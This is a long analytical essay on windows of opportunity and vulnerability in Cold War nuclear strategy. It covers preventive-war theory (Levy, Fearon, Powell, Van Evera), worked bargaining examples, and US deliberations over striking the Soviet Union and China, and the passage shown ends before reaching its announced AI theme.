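# Windows of opportunity and vulnerability in the Cold War, and what they suggest about AI races

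## What is a window of opportunity or vulnerability?

In the study of war and strategy, a window is a period in which the balance of power between two rivals is about to change, or has begun to. During a window of opportunity, a state has an advantage that it expects to lose. During a window of vulnerability, a state is, or expects to be, open to attack or coercion until it can repair a weakness. American defence analysts brought the phrase into use in the 1970s, when they feared that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy American missiles in the ground. The idea is much older, and Stephen Van Evera illustrates it in *Military Power and the Causes of War*, his lecture notes for a 2018 MIT course, with Thucydides, who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athenian power and Sparta's fear of it.

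The two terms usually describe the same shift in power from opposite sides. The United States alone had the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949. During that time it had a window of opportunity and the Soviet Union had a window of vulnerability. Both would close once the Soviet Union had a usable arsenal of its own. A state can also face both windows at once if it expects to fall from dominance to helplessness.

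Analysts can easily assume that one side's window of vulnerability is the other's window of opportunity. Colin Gray, a strategist then at the Hudson Institute, objected to this assumption in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* (1981). He argued that Western analysts had identified a period of American weakness that would last through much of the 1980s, and had concluded too quickly that Moscow had an opportunity. Henry Kissinger, the former Secretary of State, endorsed the analysts' view, estimating that the West faced five to seven dangerous years. Gray accepted most of the military calculations, but complained that nobody could cite a Soviet authority who saw the opportunity.

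### Preventive war and pre-emptive attack

The response to a closing window that worries theorists most is preventive war, which a state starts because it expects the balance of power to shift against it over months or years. The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War*, sums up the reasoning as "better now than later". Leaders of a declining state expect to have less leverage in bargaining, to face greater demands from a stronger rival, and to fight on worse terms if war comes anyway. On Levy's account, this shift in power drives the decision more than the particular quarrel between the two states does.

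A state launches a pre-emptive attack because it believes the enemy is about to strike, within days or hours. Pre-emptive and preventive attacks also differ in motive. According to Levy, pre-emptors do not want war but feel they have no choice, while preventers want war soon to avoid the risk of a worse one later. Preventers may still prefer that someone else start it. German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to block Russia's rise, but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first so that it would get the blame.

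If striking first brings a military advantage, both sides have a reason to hurry. A power shift instead gives the declining state a reason to fight early and the rising state a reason to wait. A good warning system weakens the case for pre-emption by making surprise harder, but it cannot stop a power shift caused by a rival's economic growth.

Israel's wars with Egypt illustrate both windows and pre-emption. In 1955 Egypt agreed to buy a large quantity of arms from Czechoslovakia, and in 1956 Israel attacked before Egypt could absorb them. Van Evera lists that war under windows. He lists the 1967 war under pre-emption, because Israeli leaders feared an imminent Arab attack and struck the Egyptian air force on the ground. Levy, however, uses the 1956 war to argue that prevention is a motive or strategy rather than a type of war, since other conditions were also necessary for Israel to attack.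 He can think of no war that the preventive motive alone was sufficient to cause. He also defines prevention narrowly, as a military response to an adverse shift in military power. Some authors include any action against a grave future threat, such as a loss of prestige, but he thinks this puts too many different causes under one name.

Governments have had their own reasons to blur the distinction between pre-emption and prevention. According to the foreword to Gray's monograph on the subject, written for the US Army in the 2000s, officials and many analysts had confused pre-emption, which is uncontroversial, with prevention, which is controversial. The prominent case at the time was the 2003 Iraq war, which American leaders justified largely by the fear of a future Iraqi nuclear capability. That argument is preventive in Levy's sense, whatever they called it at the time.

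Besides attacking, a declining state can build more weapons, find allies, try to contain its rival, act covertly or revive its economy. Levy distinguishes these responses from preventive war, though they have the same purpose. They matter more than war for understanding the Cold War, since the two superpowers spent enormous sums on arms but never fought each other directly.

### Where windows come from

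Van Evera sorts windows by what opens them. Some come from change inside a country, when one state expands its army or economy faster than its adversary does. His standard example is Germany, which watched the Russian army grow before 1914. Others come from diplomacy, when states change sides or become busy elsewhere. The United States went to war with Britain in 1812 while Napoleon was tying down British forces in Europe, an advantage that would last only while he kept fighting. *Military Policy and the Causes of War* (Van Evera and Mendeloff, 1998), which contains an earlier version of the course outline, calls these "internally-caused" and "externally (diplomatically)-caused" windows.

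A single window can have both kinds of cause. Van Evera lists Japan in 1941 under both. An American shipbuilding programme was going to overwhelm the Japanese navy within a few years, and the war in Europe had left the French, Dutch and British colonies in Asia almost undefended.

The notes also separate "tactical" from "strategic" windows, without defining either. The difference seems to be speed. Germany in 1914 had a slow window and a fast one. The slow one would close around 1917, when Russia was due to complete its army reforms. The fast one opened once the armies began to mobilise, because Germany could be ready weeks before Russia but would lose that advantage if it waited.

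Levy also distinguishes gradual shifts in power, which happen as populations, economies and armies grow, from sudden jumps. His examples of jumps include large arms sales, technological breakthroughs and the Trans-Siberian Railway. Once finished, the railway would let Russia move troops to East Asia, which helped persuade Japan to attack in 1904. The clearest jump is acquiring nuclear weapons, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007 to keep its adversaries from getting them. Such jumps barely show up in the usual statistical measures of national power, so studies that rely on those measures may miss the shifts that frighten governments most.

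Most of the windows that worried Cold War governments came from countries arming themselves. Some followed a sudden advance, such as the first Soviet bomb, and others followed a slow accumulation of missiles that analysts projected years ahead.

### Bombers, missiles and estimates

In the first years of the nuclear age, only aircraft could deliver the bomb. The American bombers belonged to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which later took charge of land-based missiles as well. A bomber took many hours to fly between the United States and the Soviet Union, and its crew could turn back, but it was an easy target on the ground. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) could carry a nuclear warhead the same distance in about half an hour, and nobody could recall it after launch. Both countries eventually kept most of their ICBMs in silos, underground shafts of reinforced concrete that only a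 close hit would destroy.

The great fear was a disarming first strike, an attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before they can be used. Countries protect against this with a second-strike force, made up of nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate. Missile submarines hidden at sea became the most dependable part of such a force. A country that is sure of its second strike can accept having fewer warheads than its rival, because an attacker would still lose its cities.

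Disarming an opponent is difficult. Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles in silos and its rival fires two warheads at each. If each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its silo, and the two chances are independent, then 4 per cent of the silos survive. That leaves 40 missiles, enough to destroy dozens of cities, not counting submarines or bombers. Gray, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, wrote that silo-based missiles carried only about 30 per cent of the payload of American strategic forces. He added that Soviet planners had to consider that the United States might launch its missiles before the attack arrived.

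The 80 per cent in that example depends mainly on accuracy. Analysts express accuracy as circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half of a missile's warheads are expected to land. Halving the CEP raises the chance of destroying a hardened silo about as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful. A small mistake about the accuracy of the other side's missiles could therefore make a safe force look vulnerable on paper.

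Such mistakes were hard to avoid, because American officials had to infer most of what they knew about Soviet forces. They relied mainly on National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), which gave the American intelligence agencies' agreed judgement on a question and recorded any dissents. An estimate of Soviet missiles included a count of existing missiles and a projection of what the Soviet Union would have several years later. The count became much better after August 1960, when an American reconnaissance satellite first returned film of the Soviet Union. The projection, which officials needed to predict a future window, was much less reliable because it depended on guesses about Soviet factories, budgets and plans.

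The nuclear balance changed greatly over forty years. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and used two against Japan that August; the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Both had hydrogen bombs by the middle of the 1950s, but only the United States had a large bomber force with bases close to its opponent, and in 1960 the Soviet Union still had roughly a tenth as many warheads. The Soviet Union flew the first ICBM in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik that October, but the United States deployed missiles faster and held a wide lead during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A long Soviet build-up followed. Gray dates it from 1964 and thinks it succeeded because the United States chose not to compete vigorously for most of fifteen years. Soviet ICBMs outnumbered American ones by the early 1970s, and in 1972 the two governments signed their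 first agreement to limit strategic arms. Both then fitted missiles with several warheads that could fly to separate targets, which made silos look more vulnerable. By 1985 each side had more than 20,000 nuclear warheads, and neither could have attacked the other without expecting to be destroyed.

### When is a window real?

There is no standard test for telling a real window from an imagined one. The following sections use three checks that no author cited here sets out in this form. A window counts as real only if it passes all three.

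- **Capability:** the forecast shift in capability happened.
- **Consequence:** it was large enough to change the outcome of a war or a threat.
- **Intention:** the favoured side was ready to use it.

Capability is the easiest to settle, at least once archives open and historians can count the missiles. Consequence takes more judgement. For example, if an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to break through, a state that moves from equality to a two-to-one advantage still cannot win. Van Evera says that windows are larger where conquest is easy, because a small edge in forces then brings a large gain in territory. Conquest is about as hard as it can be between countries with second-strike forces, so a lead of thousands of warheads may change nothing. A lead might still matter for threats if leaders on either side believed that it did, so the check covers coercion as well as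 war.

Intention is the hardest to establish. Gray's article shows how a window could fail this test. He granted that the Soviet Union had a temporary and partial military advantage, but listed reasons for its leaders to be cautious: an economy that could not keep up if the United States mobilised, East European allies of doubtful loyalty, and a political system that might not survive a visible defeat. Soviet doctrine also treated exploiting a fleeting moment as "adventurism", a cardinal sin. Gray inferred all this without access to Soviet records. Defence planners can fairly object to relying on judgements of intention, because intentions can change faster than forces, and a government that waits for proof of hostile intent may get it too late. Fear of a window may therefore have been reasonable at the time, even if hindsight shows that the other side did not intend to exploit it.

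*Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (Levy, 1987) traces the preventive motive to leaders' perceptions that their state is declining. A mistaken perception affects leaders just as an accurate one does, so fear alone can set policy. Most such perceptions seem to be mistaken. In both 1998 and 2018, Van Evera described windows as "common in perception, rare in reality".

The window of the 1970s may be an example. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) concludes that the United States seriously overestimated the Soviet ICBM force's capabilities, and that the window never existed. By 1981, partly in response to this supposed window, the United States was planning to deploy 200 MX missiles, a new and very accurate type. Soviet forces depended on silos far more than American forces did, and Gray estimated that the MX would eventually threaten more than 70 per cent of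 the Soviet payload. The United States deployed only 50, but Soviet planners in 1981 had to prepare for all 200.

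## Why would a closing window lead to war or block agreement?

A state losing its advantage may want to fight while it can still win, but Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that a theory of preventive war must also explain why that state and its rising rival don't make a deal instead. War takes lives and money, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement it would produce. The rising state also has good reason to avoid war while it is still weak, and could offer its rival land, money or influence to keep the peace. Because both sides could gain from a deal, the balance of power cannot explain a war by itself, as Baliga and Sjostrom point out in a survey of this research.

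Fearon finds two convincing explanations for why rational leaders would go to war. First, each side may know things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and may have reasons to bluff about them, so each may misjudge what the other would accept. Second, they may face a commitment problem, in which both sides can see a deal they prefer to war, but one will later have a reason to break it and nobody can make that side comply. Fearon argues that preventive war comes from this second problem.

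### The commitment problem

Fearon's argument concerns two states dividing a stream of benefits, such as the revenue from a territory. In each period the rising state demands a share, and the declining state either accepts or goes to war. Whoever wins a war receives all the benefits from then on. The argument has five steps.

1. The rising state will be more likely to win a war next period than it is now.
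2. The declining state will then accept worse terms rather than fight, so the rising state will demand more.
3. The rising state can promise now that it will not do this, but no court or police force can hold it to the promise, and it will gain by breaking it.
4. The declining state can therefore count only on what it receives now, plus whatever its reduced strength will still secure later.
5. The rising state cannot hand over more now than there is to share now. If the total is worth less to the declining state than fighting, it attacks.

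In Fearon's argument, each state knows how strong the other is and what it wants, and each would like to avoid the costs of war. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept, so it can have a reason to fight even if it doesn't expect an attack. Levy, by contrast, had counted the probability of a future war among the factors that strengthen the preventive motive, along with how fast the state expects to decline, how far behind it expects to fall and its chance of victory.

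Fearon uses 1914 as an example. Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, to avoid an attack by Germany and Austria-Hungary while Russia was still building up its army. But a stronger Russia could have pushed harder there, and Austria would have had to accept it. Fearon calls such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". He does not claim that this problem alone caused the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would back down. Their fear of Russia's growth made them more willing to risk war.

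### A worked example

Suppose the prize yields 1 per period, and both states value a payoff next period at 0.9 times the same payoff today (a discount factor of 0.9). The whole stream (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) is then worth 10. A war settles ownership for good and reduces the declining state's payoff by 3. That state would win a war now with probability 0.7, so war now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 3 = 4 to it.

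Now suppose the declining state expects its chance of winning to fall to 0.3 next period and stay there. War would then be worth 0.3 × 10 − 3 = 0, so the rising state could take the whole prize from then on without provoking a fight. Peace can therefore give the declining state at most the whole prize for the current period, which is worth 1. Fighting now is worth 4, so the declining state fights.

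If the true figure for next period is 0.65, war will still be worth 3.5 to the declining state then, so the rising state will have to leave it at least that much. This is worth 0.9 × 3.5 = 3.15 today. Adding the whole prize for the current period, the declining state can get 4.15 from peace, slightly more than from war, so a deal is possible.

A false forecast is therefore enough to cause a war. If the true figure is 0.65 but intelligence analysts predict 0.3, the declining state will start a war it didn't need to fight. The rising state would like to correct the mistake, but it would also deny the forecast if it were true, so its rival has little reason to believe the denial.

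The declining state would fight even if it had little confidence in the forecast. If it thinks that its chance next period will be either 0.3 or 0.65, a 5 per cent probability of the lower figure is enough to make it fight, because it loses only 0.15 if it attacks by mistake but 3 if it waits by mistake. But in this example leaders decide only once and have no chance to learn. *Peaceful Uncertainty* studies states that must estimate future power from past and present capabilities and keep revising their estimates. It finds that commitment problems still cause wars under these conditions, but fewer than earlier models predict.

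A higher cost of war can remove the declining state's reason to fight now. If war costs it 7 instead of 3, fighting now is worth nothing. Even if its chance of winning will fall to 0.3, the state does better to take the prize for one period and lose it afterwards than to fight now.

| Cost of war | Chance of winning now | Chance next period | Value of war now | Most that peace can give | Result |
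|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 4 | 1 | War |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 4 | 4.15 | Deal possible |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | Deal possible |

These numbers depend on Fearon's assumption that the rising state makes take-it-or-leave-it demands, and so keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. Suppose instead that the rising state would also lose 3 by fighting, and that the declining state could bargain for all of the savings. The rising state could secure only 0.7 × 10 − 3 = 4 by fighting next period, which would leave 6 for the declining state. The declining state could then get 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 from peace, so it would have no reason to attack. The example shows how a closing window can cause a war, but not how often this happens.

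### How fast is too fast?

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a condition for war that does not depend on who makes the demands. Call the rising state 1 and the declining state 2. B is the value of the whole prize, and M is what a state could secure for itself by fighting, after the costs of war. State 1 will never settle for less than it could get by fighting next period, so it cannot credibly promise its rival more than the remainder. Peace breaks down when

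δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

where δ is the discount factor and t is the current period. The left side measures how much the rising state's power grows in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the two states save between them by not fighting. If power shifts by more than the surplus, no division of the prize can make up for it.

In the example, war costs each side 3, the shift is 3.6 and the surplus is 6, so a peaceful deal is possible if the bargaining is not too one-sided. If war costs each side only 1, the shift is 3.4 and the surplus is 2. The rising state could then credibly offer the declining state no more than 4.6, which is less than the 6 that war now would be worth to it.

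The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose the cost of war is still 1 for each side, but the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.3 in four steps of 0.1 instead of all at once. The shift in any single period is then at most 0.7, well below the surplus of 2, and the two states can adjust their deal as they go. This is a reason to worry more about the sudden jumps in power that Levy describes, such as a rival's first nuclear weapon, than about a slow change in the relative size of two economies.

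Powell also shows that the same condition covers pre-emptive attack. A state that negotiates when it could strike first gives its rival the chance to strike first instead, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. Suppose each side would win with probability 0.6 if it struck first and 0.4 if its rival did. If both states are very patient, no agreement is stable unless war would destroy at least a sixth of the prize. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out every deal. European leaders in July 1914 exaggerated the value of moving first, but they had lived at peace with the same military technology for years. He thinks such advantages mostly make war more likely by leaving fewer deals that both sides would keep.

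A concession can also create the shift in power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to help defend Leningrad. According to Fearon, the Finns refused largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. The Soviet Union then attacked, starting a costly war that neither country had wanted.

### What nuclear retaliation changes

The last row of the table gives the argument that nuclear weapons stop this mechanism from leading to war. On Fearon's account, preventive war is rational when the expected decline is large relative to the losses from war. If those losses include most of a country's cities, it is hard to think of a decline that would justify war. Mistaken forecasts also become less dangerous, because attacking by mistake is now far worse than waiting by mistake.

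But this protection depends on the rival being able to retaliate. A state that could destroy its rival's arsenal in a first strike would risk much less by attacking, but it would have to act before the rival built a force that could survive the strike and retaliate. By this logic, the most dangerous years are those when the rival's arsenal is small and exposed. A nuclear monopoly should therefore tempt leaders to attack much more than a lead of several thousand warheads over a rival that can already destroy their country.

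A high cost of war does not remove the fear of coercion either. In the example, a state that faces a cost of 7 will not fight, so it has no way to resist the rising state's demands. The rising state also fears retaliation and may not dare to use its advantage. But leaders who doubt that their rival is as afraid as they are could worry about a closing window even if they don't expect an attack.

Powell describes a second route to war that does not involve a shift in power. States have to pay for deterrence every year, perhaps for ever, while a victorious war might end the expense. Suppose that two patient states together spend 10 per cent of their resources on arms, and that a war would destroy only 8 per cent. At least one of them will then prefer to fight. President Eisenhower expressed a similar worry in a 1953 letter to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, writing that the cost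 of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely would "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". Powell notes that Eisenhower apparently believed the United States could deter a Soviet attack; his concern was the continuing expense. A war that destroyed most of both countries would save them nothing, so secure retaliation weakens this motive as well.

### Haste, demands and distrust

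In his lecture notes, Van Evera lists several ways that closing windows can do damage without causing a deliberate attack. A declining state may make more belligerent demands because it thinks a war now would not be so bad. His example is the United States in the 1950s. A declining state may also rush its diplomacy to settle disputes before it weakens. He thinks haste cut short negotiations between Britain and France in 1755, across Europe in 1914, and between the Soviet Union and Finland in 1939. Leaders in a hurry also have little time to warn each other, so one side can underestimate the other's willingness to fight, as Germany did with Britain in 1914.

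The commitment problem leads most directly to distrust. If a rising state will be able to break its promises later, its rivals have little reason to settle disputes with it now. Van Evera's example is Arabs and Jews in the 1930s. He adds that rising states can also become more aggressive. He follows the political scientist Robert Gilpin, who argued that growing power leads states to expect higher status and a wider sphere of influence.

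Van Evera offers these as hypotheses, with a few words on each case. They are hard to separate. For example, he uses the Finnish case to illustrate haste, while Fearon uses it to illustrate distrust. Both could be right, but then the case doesn't show whether haste or distrust mattered more.

Van Evera (1998) argues in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that agreements are especially hard to reach when leaders believe conquest is easy. A state can gain more by cheating, so others expect it to cheat. Each side bargains harder, because a small gain for its rival could threaten its survival. Both sides need better verification, since even a minor violation might be dangerous, but they are also more secretive about their forces, which makes verification harder. Governments end up negotiating only about the few things they can check with near certainty. Secrecy can also open new windows,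 because a state that discovers its rival's build-up late will respond late.

Fearon has pointed out that easy conquest could instead make leaders more cautious, because it makes war riskier for everyone. Van Evera accepts the logic but says that very few policymakers have ever reasoned that way. He also argues that a mistaken belief that conquest is easy does as much harm as a correct one. If so, second-strike forces will calm a rivalry only when leaders trust them to survive a first strike.

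### Who should refuse a freeze?

An arms freeze stops both sides from adding to their forces. If one side is ahead and the other is catching up, a freeze lets the leader keep an advantage it was about to lose. The leader should therefore want a freeze, and the follower should refuse it.

The follower has a reason to accept a freeze if the leader would otherwise attack. Suppose the freeze holds the chances of winning in the worked example at 0.7 for the leader and 0.3 for the follower. War would still be worth 4 to the leader, so the follower would have to leave the leader 4 of the prize's 10 and could keep the other 6. If the follower refuses and the leader attacks, the follower's 0.3 chance of winning the whole prize is worth 3 before subtracting its losses from the war, so it does better by accepting the freeze.

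Fearon says that a rising state can gain by limiting its new strength or giving some of it away. He thinks this may explain why a European power that took new territory was once expected to let its rivals make matching gains. But a follower that does not believe the threat of attack has much less reason to hold back. The prospect of nuclear retaliation could therefore make a freeze harder to agree on, even as it makes war less likely.

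The leader gains from a freeze only if it can verify it and expects it to last. If the follower cheats in secret, it advances while the leader stands still, and the leader may discover the change all at once. By Powell's reasoning, this is more dangerous than the gradual catching up that the freeze was meant to stop. A freeze that ends after a few years could also cause a sudden shift, because the side with idle factories and finished designs can build fastest. Arms control experts call this "breakout", and Van Evera asks in his notes how an agreement could equalise how fast each side could do it. A leader that has no answer may prefer to keep building because it doubts the freeze would hold, while the follower may refuse a freeze because it expects it to last.

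This assumes that both governments know who is ahead. If each believes it is behind and catching up, both should refuse a freeze. A follower might still accept a freeze that hurts its military position if it badly needs to save money or fears an accidental war more than it values catching up.

### When the power shift is a choice

Fearon and Powell treat a shift in power as something that happens to states, as when one economy grows faster than another. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, object that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, which governments choose to make. This changes the prediction, because a government that can see its rival start a weapons programme can threaten to attack before the programme is finished. The rival knows this and does not start, so there is no shift in power and no war.

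The danger arises when a government can hide its investment in a weapon, because it may be tempted to build in secret and reveal the weapon only once it is finished. Its adversary knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence of a weapons programme, so it could attack a state that has none. The 2003 invasion of Iraq seems to fit this pattern, since inspectors found no active nuclear programme afterwards.

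In Fearon's model, two states can go to war even when they know everything about each other, but in Debs and Monteiro's, perfect transparency about the decision to arm is enough to prevent war. Inspections and good intelligence are therefore more valuable when the expected shift in power comes from a weapons programme than when it comes from economic growth.

Their result also depends on the arming state believing that its rival would attack. Russia built the Trans-Siberian Railway even though it could not hide it. According to Fearon, Russian leaders refused to compromise with Japan before the war of 1904 largely because they thought Japan would not dare to attack. A threat to attack is even harder to believe when the target can retaliate with nuclear weapons. A government may then see its rival's build-up clearly and still be unable to stop it by threatening war.

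The declining state then has to rely on alternatives to war. It can arm, which addresses the decline directly. If arming raises its expected chance of winning from 0.3 back to 0.65, war no longer occurs in the worked example. But the state has to keep paying for the weapons, and its rival may now see its own window closing. Alliances can restore the balance faster than new factories can, although allies may break their promises.

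Waiting demands the least of a government, and it is the best response if the forecast of decline turns out to be wrong. Van Evera cites Bismarck, the German chancellor, who compared preventive war to "suicide from fear of death". A rising power may run into economic trouble or make enemies of its neighbours, and if neither happens, a government that has waited can still arm or look for allies. But it may have fewer options by then, and without nuclear weapons it could lose a great deal. A state with a dependable second-strike force can safely wait much longer.

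## Did nuclear powers consider attacking before a rival caught up?

A nuclear power presumably has the most reason to start a preventive war while its rival has few or no nuclear weapons. The United States was in that position with the Soviet Union after 1945 and with China in the early 1960s, as was the Soviet Union with China in 1969. In all three cases, officials raised the possibility of an attack, but their government let the rival build its arsenal.

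### The American monopoly

General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy, which the United States proposed that year in the Baruch Plan. In 1948 Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition, told the American ambassador in London that the West should order the Soviet Union out of Berlin and eastern Germany, and raze its cities if it refused.

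Russell and Churchill hoped an ultimatum would work without a war. But a government that issued one had to be ready to fight, and American planners were not confident of winning. In May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, reported that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe.

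By June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them. The Soviet Union could reach American cities only by sending bombers on one-way missions or by smuggling bombs into harbours on merchant ships. The American lead was enormous, but it may not have been enough to win a preventive war.

### NSC-68 and the danger of 1954

The first Soviet nuclear test, in August 1949, came earlier than most American forecasts. Stuart Symington, the Secretary of the Air Force, wanted a faster build-up and warned that "disaster could be imminent" if the atomic balance shifted to the Soviet Union, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In January 1950 President Truman ordered a policy review. Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, led the team that wrote it from February to April, according to *America's Cold Warrior*, a study of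 his career. Their secret report, the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, argued for rearmament.

Nitze's team expected that within four or five years the Soviet Union would be able to launch a devastating surprise atomic attack. The team thought that unless the United States greatly strengthened its forces and defences, it could not be reasonably sure of surviving the first blow and going on to win. The National Security Council received an intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would have 10 to 20 bombs in mid-1950, 45 to 90 in mid-1952 and 200 in mid-1954. The team treated 200 as the critical number because it thought that with that many bombs, the Soviet Union could hit American targets with a hundred. American planners came to treat 1954 as the year of greatest danger.

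The 1950 US policy paper NSC-68 rejected attacking the Soviet Union first for two reasons. A powerful American strike would probably not make the Soviet government surrender, and Soviet forces could still seize most of Europe and Asia. Many Americans would also find a surprise attack repugnant. The paper made an exception if a Soviet attack was under way or imminent, when an American strike would be pre-emptive rather than preventive.

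NSC-68 instead recommended building up rapidly and putting off serious negotiations until the build-up had started, because any earlier agreement would reflect American weakness. Van Evera expects a declining state to hurry its diplomacy, but Nitze's team had a reason to delay because it thought the United States could reverse its decline.

Truman hesitated over the cost until North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and then roughly tripled defence spending. The war also led some officials to talk publicly about preventive war. In August the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech that the United States start a war to force other countries to cooperate for peace. Soon afterwards Major General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases within a week if ordered to. The administration disowned Matthews's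 speech and the Air Force suspended Anderson. In a broadcast on 1 September, Truman said that Americans did not believe in preventive war and called it a weapon of dictators.

### What Eisenhower considered

President Eisenhower took office in January 1953 and heard a more careful version of the argument again that July, when three teams presented rival strategies to the National Security Council during Project Solarium. James Lay, the Council's executive secretary, circulated summaries (Lay (1953), in *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary (Lay)*). One team argued that time was working against the United States and proposed rolling back Soviet power, even at a greater risk of general war.

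In the September letter to Dulles that Powell quotes, Eisenhower went further. He wrote that if an endless arms race threatened to end in war or dictatorship, Americans would have to ask whether their duty to future generations required them to start the war at the best moment they could choose. He was describing where such a race might lead, and he gave no order to prepare for war. In December he proposed Atoms for Peace, under which nuclear powers would give fissile material to an international agency for peaceful use. By the end of the month, Eisenhower (1953) had told his adviser C. D. Jackson that he wanted to start on the next steps at once if Dulles and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission agreed.

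Military planners raised the question again in the spring of 1954, when a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the United States consider deliberately bringing on a war soon, before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious threat. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army Chief of Staff, objected that this would betray the country's founding principles. Eisenhower's objection was more practical. In June he asked senior officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins, without a government and with its people starving.

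Eisenhower told reporters in August 1954 that preventive war had become impossible. In January 1955 he approved a statement of basic security policy, NSC 5501, that committed the United States to rejecting both preventive war and any act intended to provoke war. Truman had already ruled out preventive war in public, but NSC 5501 included the rule in the secret guidance that officials used for planning.

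### Did the fading lead shape policy?

The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988/89) that preventive thinking was surprisingly widespread in these years, and was part of a broader worry about the nuclear balance that affected how much risk American leaders would take. In the winter of 1950–51, when Chinese troops were driving American forces back in Korea, the Truman administration avoided extending the war to China partly because it thought the United States was not ready to fight the Soviet Union. By 1953 the build-up had produced much larger forces, and the Eisenhower administration was willing to consider attacking China if the armistice talks failed, with nuclear weapons if necessary. On Trachtenberg's reading, American leaders became bolder as the balance improved, and knew that the improvement would not last.

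A sceptic could argue that the United States never came close to starting a war with the Soviet Union. No president ordered preparations for one, and in 1950 the two men who came closest to publicly advocating one got no support from their superiors. The change over Korea also has other explanations. Eisenhower had promised to end the war, and Stalin's death in March 1953 may have done more than American threats to produce the armistice that July.

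These positions are compatible, since a government can let a closing window affect its budget and its willingness to escalate without intending to attack. Trachtenberg's case is strongest for the rearmament after 1950, because Nitze's team based its recommendation on a forecast of Soviet bombs. It is also fairly strong for the caution of 1950–51, when officials gave military weakness as a reason for restraint. It is weaker for 1953, when much else had changed, and the evidence that leaders seriously intended preventive war is weaker still. Eisenhower's letter of September 1953 is the most alarming document of the period, but he argued against preventive war over the following year.

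The danger year, 1954, passed without a Soviet attack. The forecast of Soviet bombs was close, since later estimates put the stockpile that year at about 150. But the Soviet Union still had no bomber in service that could attack most of the United States and return, and the American stockpile had grown to more than 1,500. The Gaither Report of 1957, the next official warning of a dangerous period, gave a new timetable.

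### Kennedy, Johnson and the Chinese bomb

China was a much weaker opponent than the Soviet Union. In 1963 it had no nuclear weapons and could not attack American territory, so the United States could strike first without fearing that China would destroy American cities. But American officials had to worry about what the Soviet Union might do, and about Chinese retaliation in Asia.

Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to show that officials did much more than talk about an attack, and that McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, was at the centre of the effort. Bundy later dismissed the White House discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". One adviser recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be the "most significant and worst event of the 1960s". In January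 1963 Bundy told the director of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be intolerable, and that the United States should be prepared to act if China refused to stop.

That April, civilian officials asked how to make China sign a test ban treaty, and the Joint Chiefs sent the Pentagon a list of options. It included sabotage or invasion by Chinese Nationalist forces from Taiwan, a naval blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, conventional air attacks on nuclear sites and the use of a nuclear weapon on one Chinese target. General Curtis LeMay, the acting chairman, thought open force was unrealistic because China might sign under duress and then break its word (a commitment problem), and an American attack might bring retaliation and a wider war. He thought the chances of success would be better if the Soviet Union approved.

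Kennedy therefore tried to recruit the Soviet Union, whose alliance with China was breaking down. Bundy raised the matter with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in May 1963, without success. In July Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his envoy to the test ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would take action himself or accept American action. Khrushchev would not discuss it, and said that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained because countries without them shouted the loudest. He also had political reasons to refuse. Some of his colleagues were already unhappy about the quarrel with China, and other communist parties would have been appalled to learn that he was plotting against it with the Americans.

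American officials then considered acting without him. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid and told Kennedy that CIA officials considered it feasible. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to a site as remote as Baotou, in northern China, without the Chinese shooting their planes down. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. Even so, the CIA director and Chiang agreed to set up a joint planning group. In December the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for a conventional air attack. It required so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

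### Why the United States let China test

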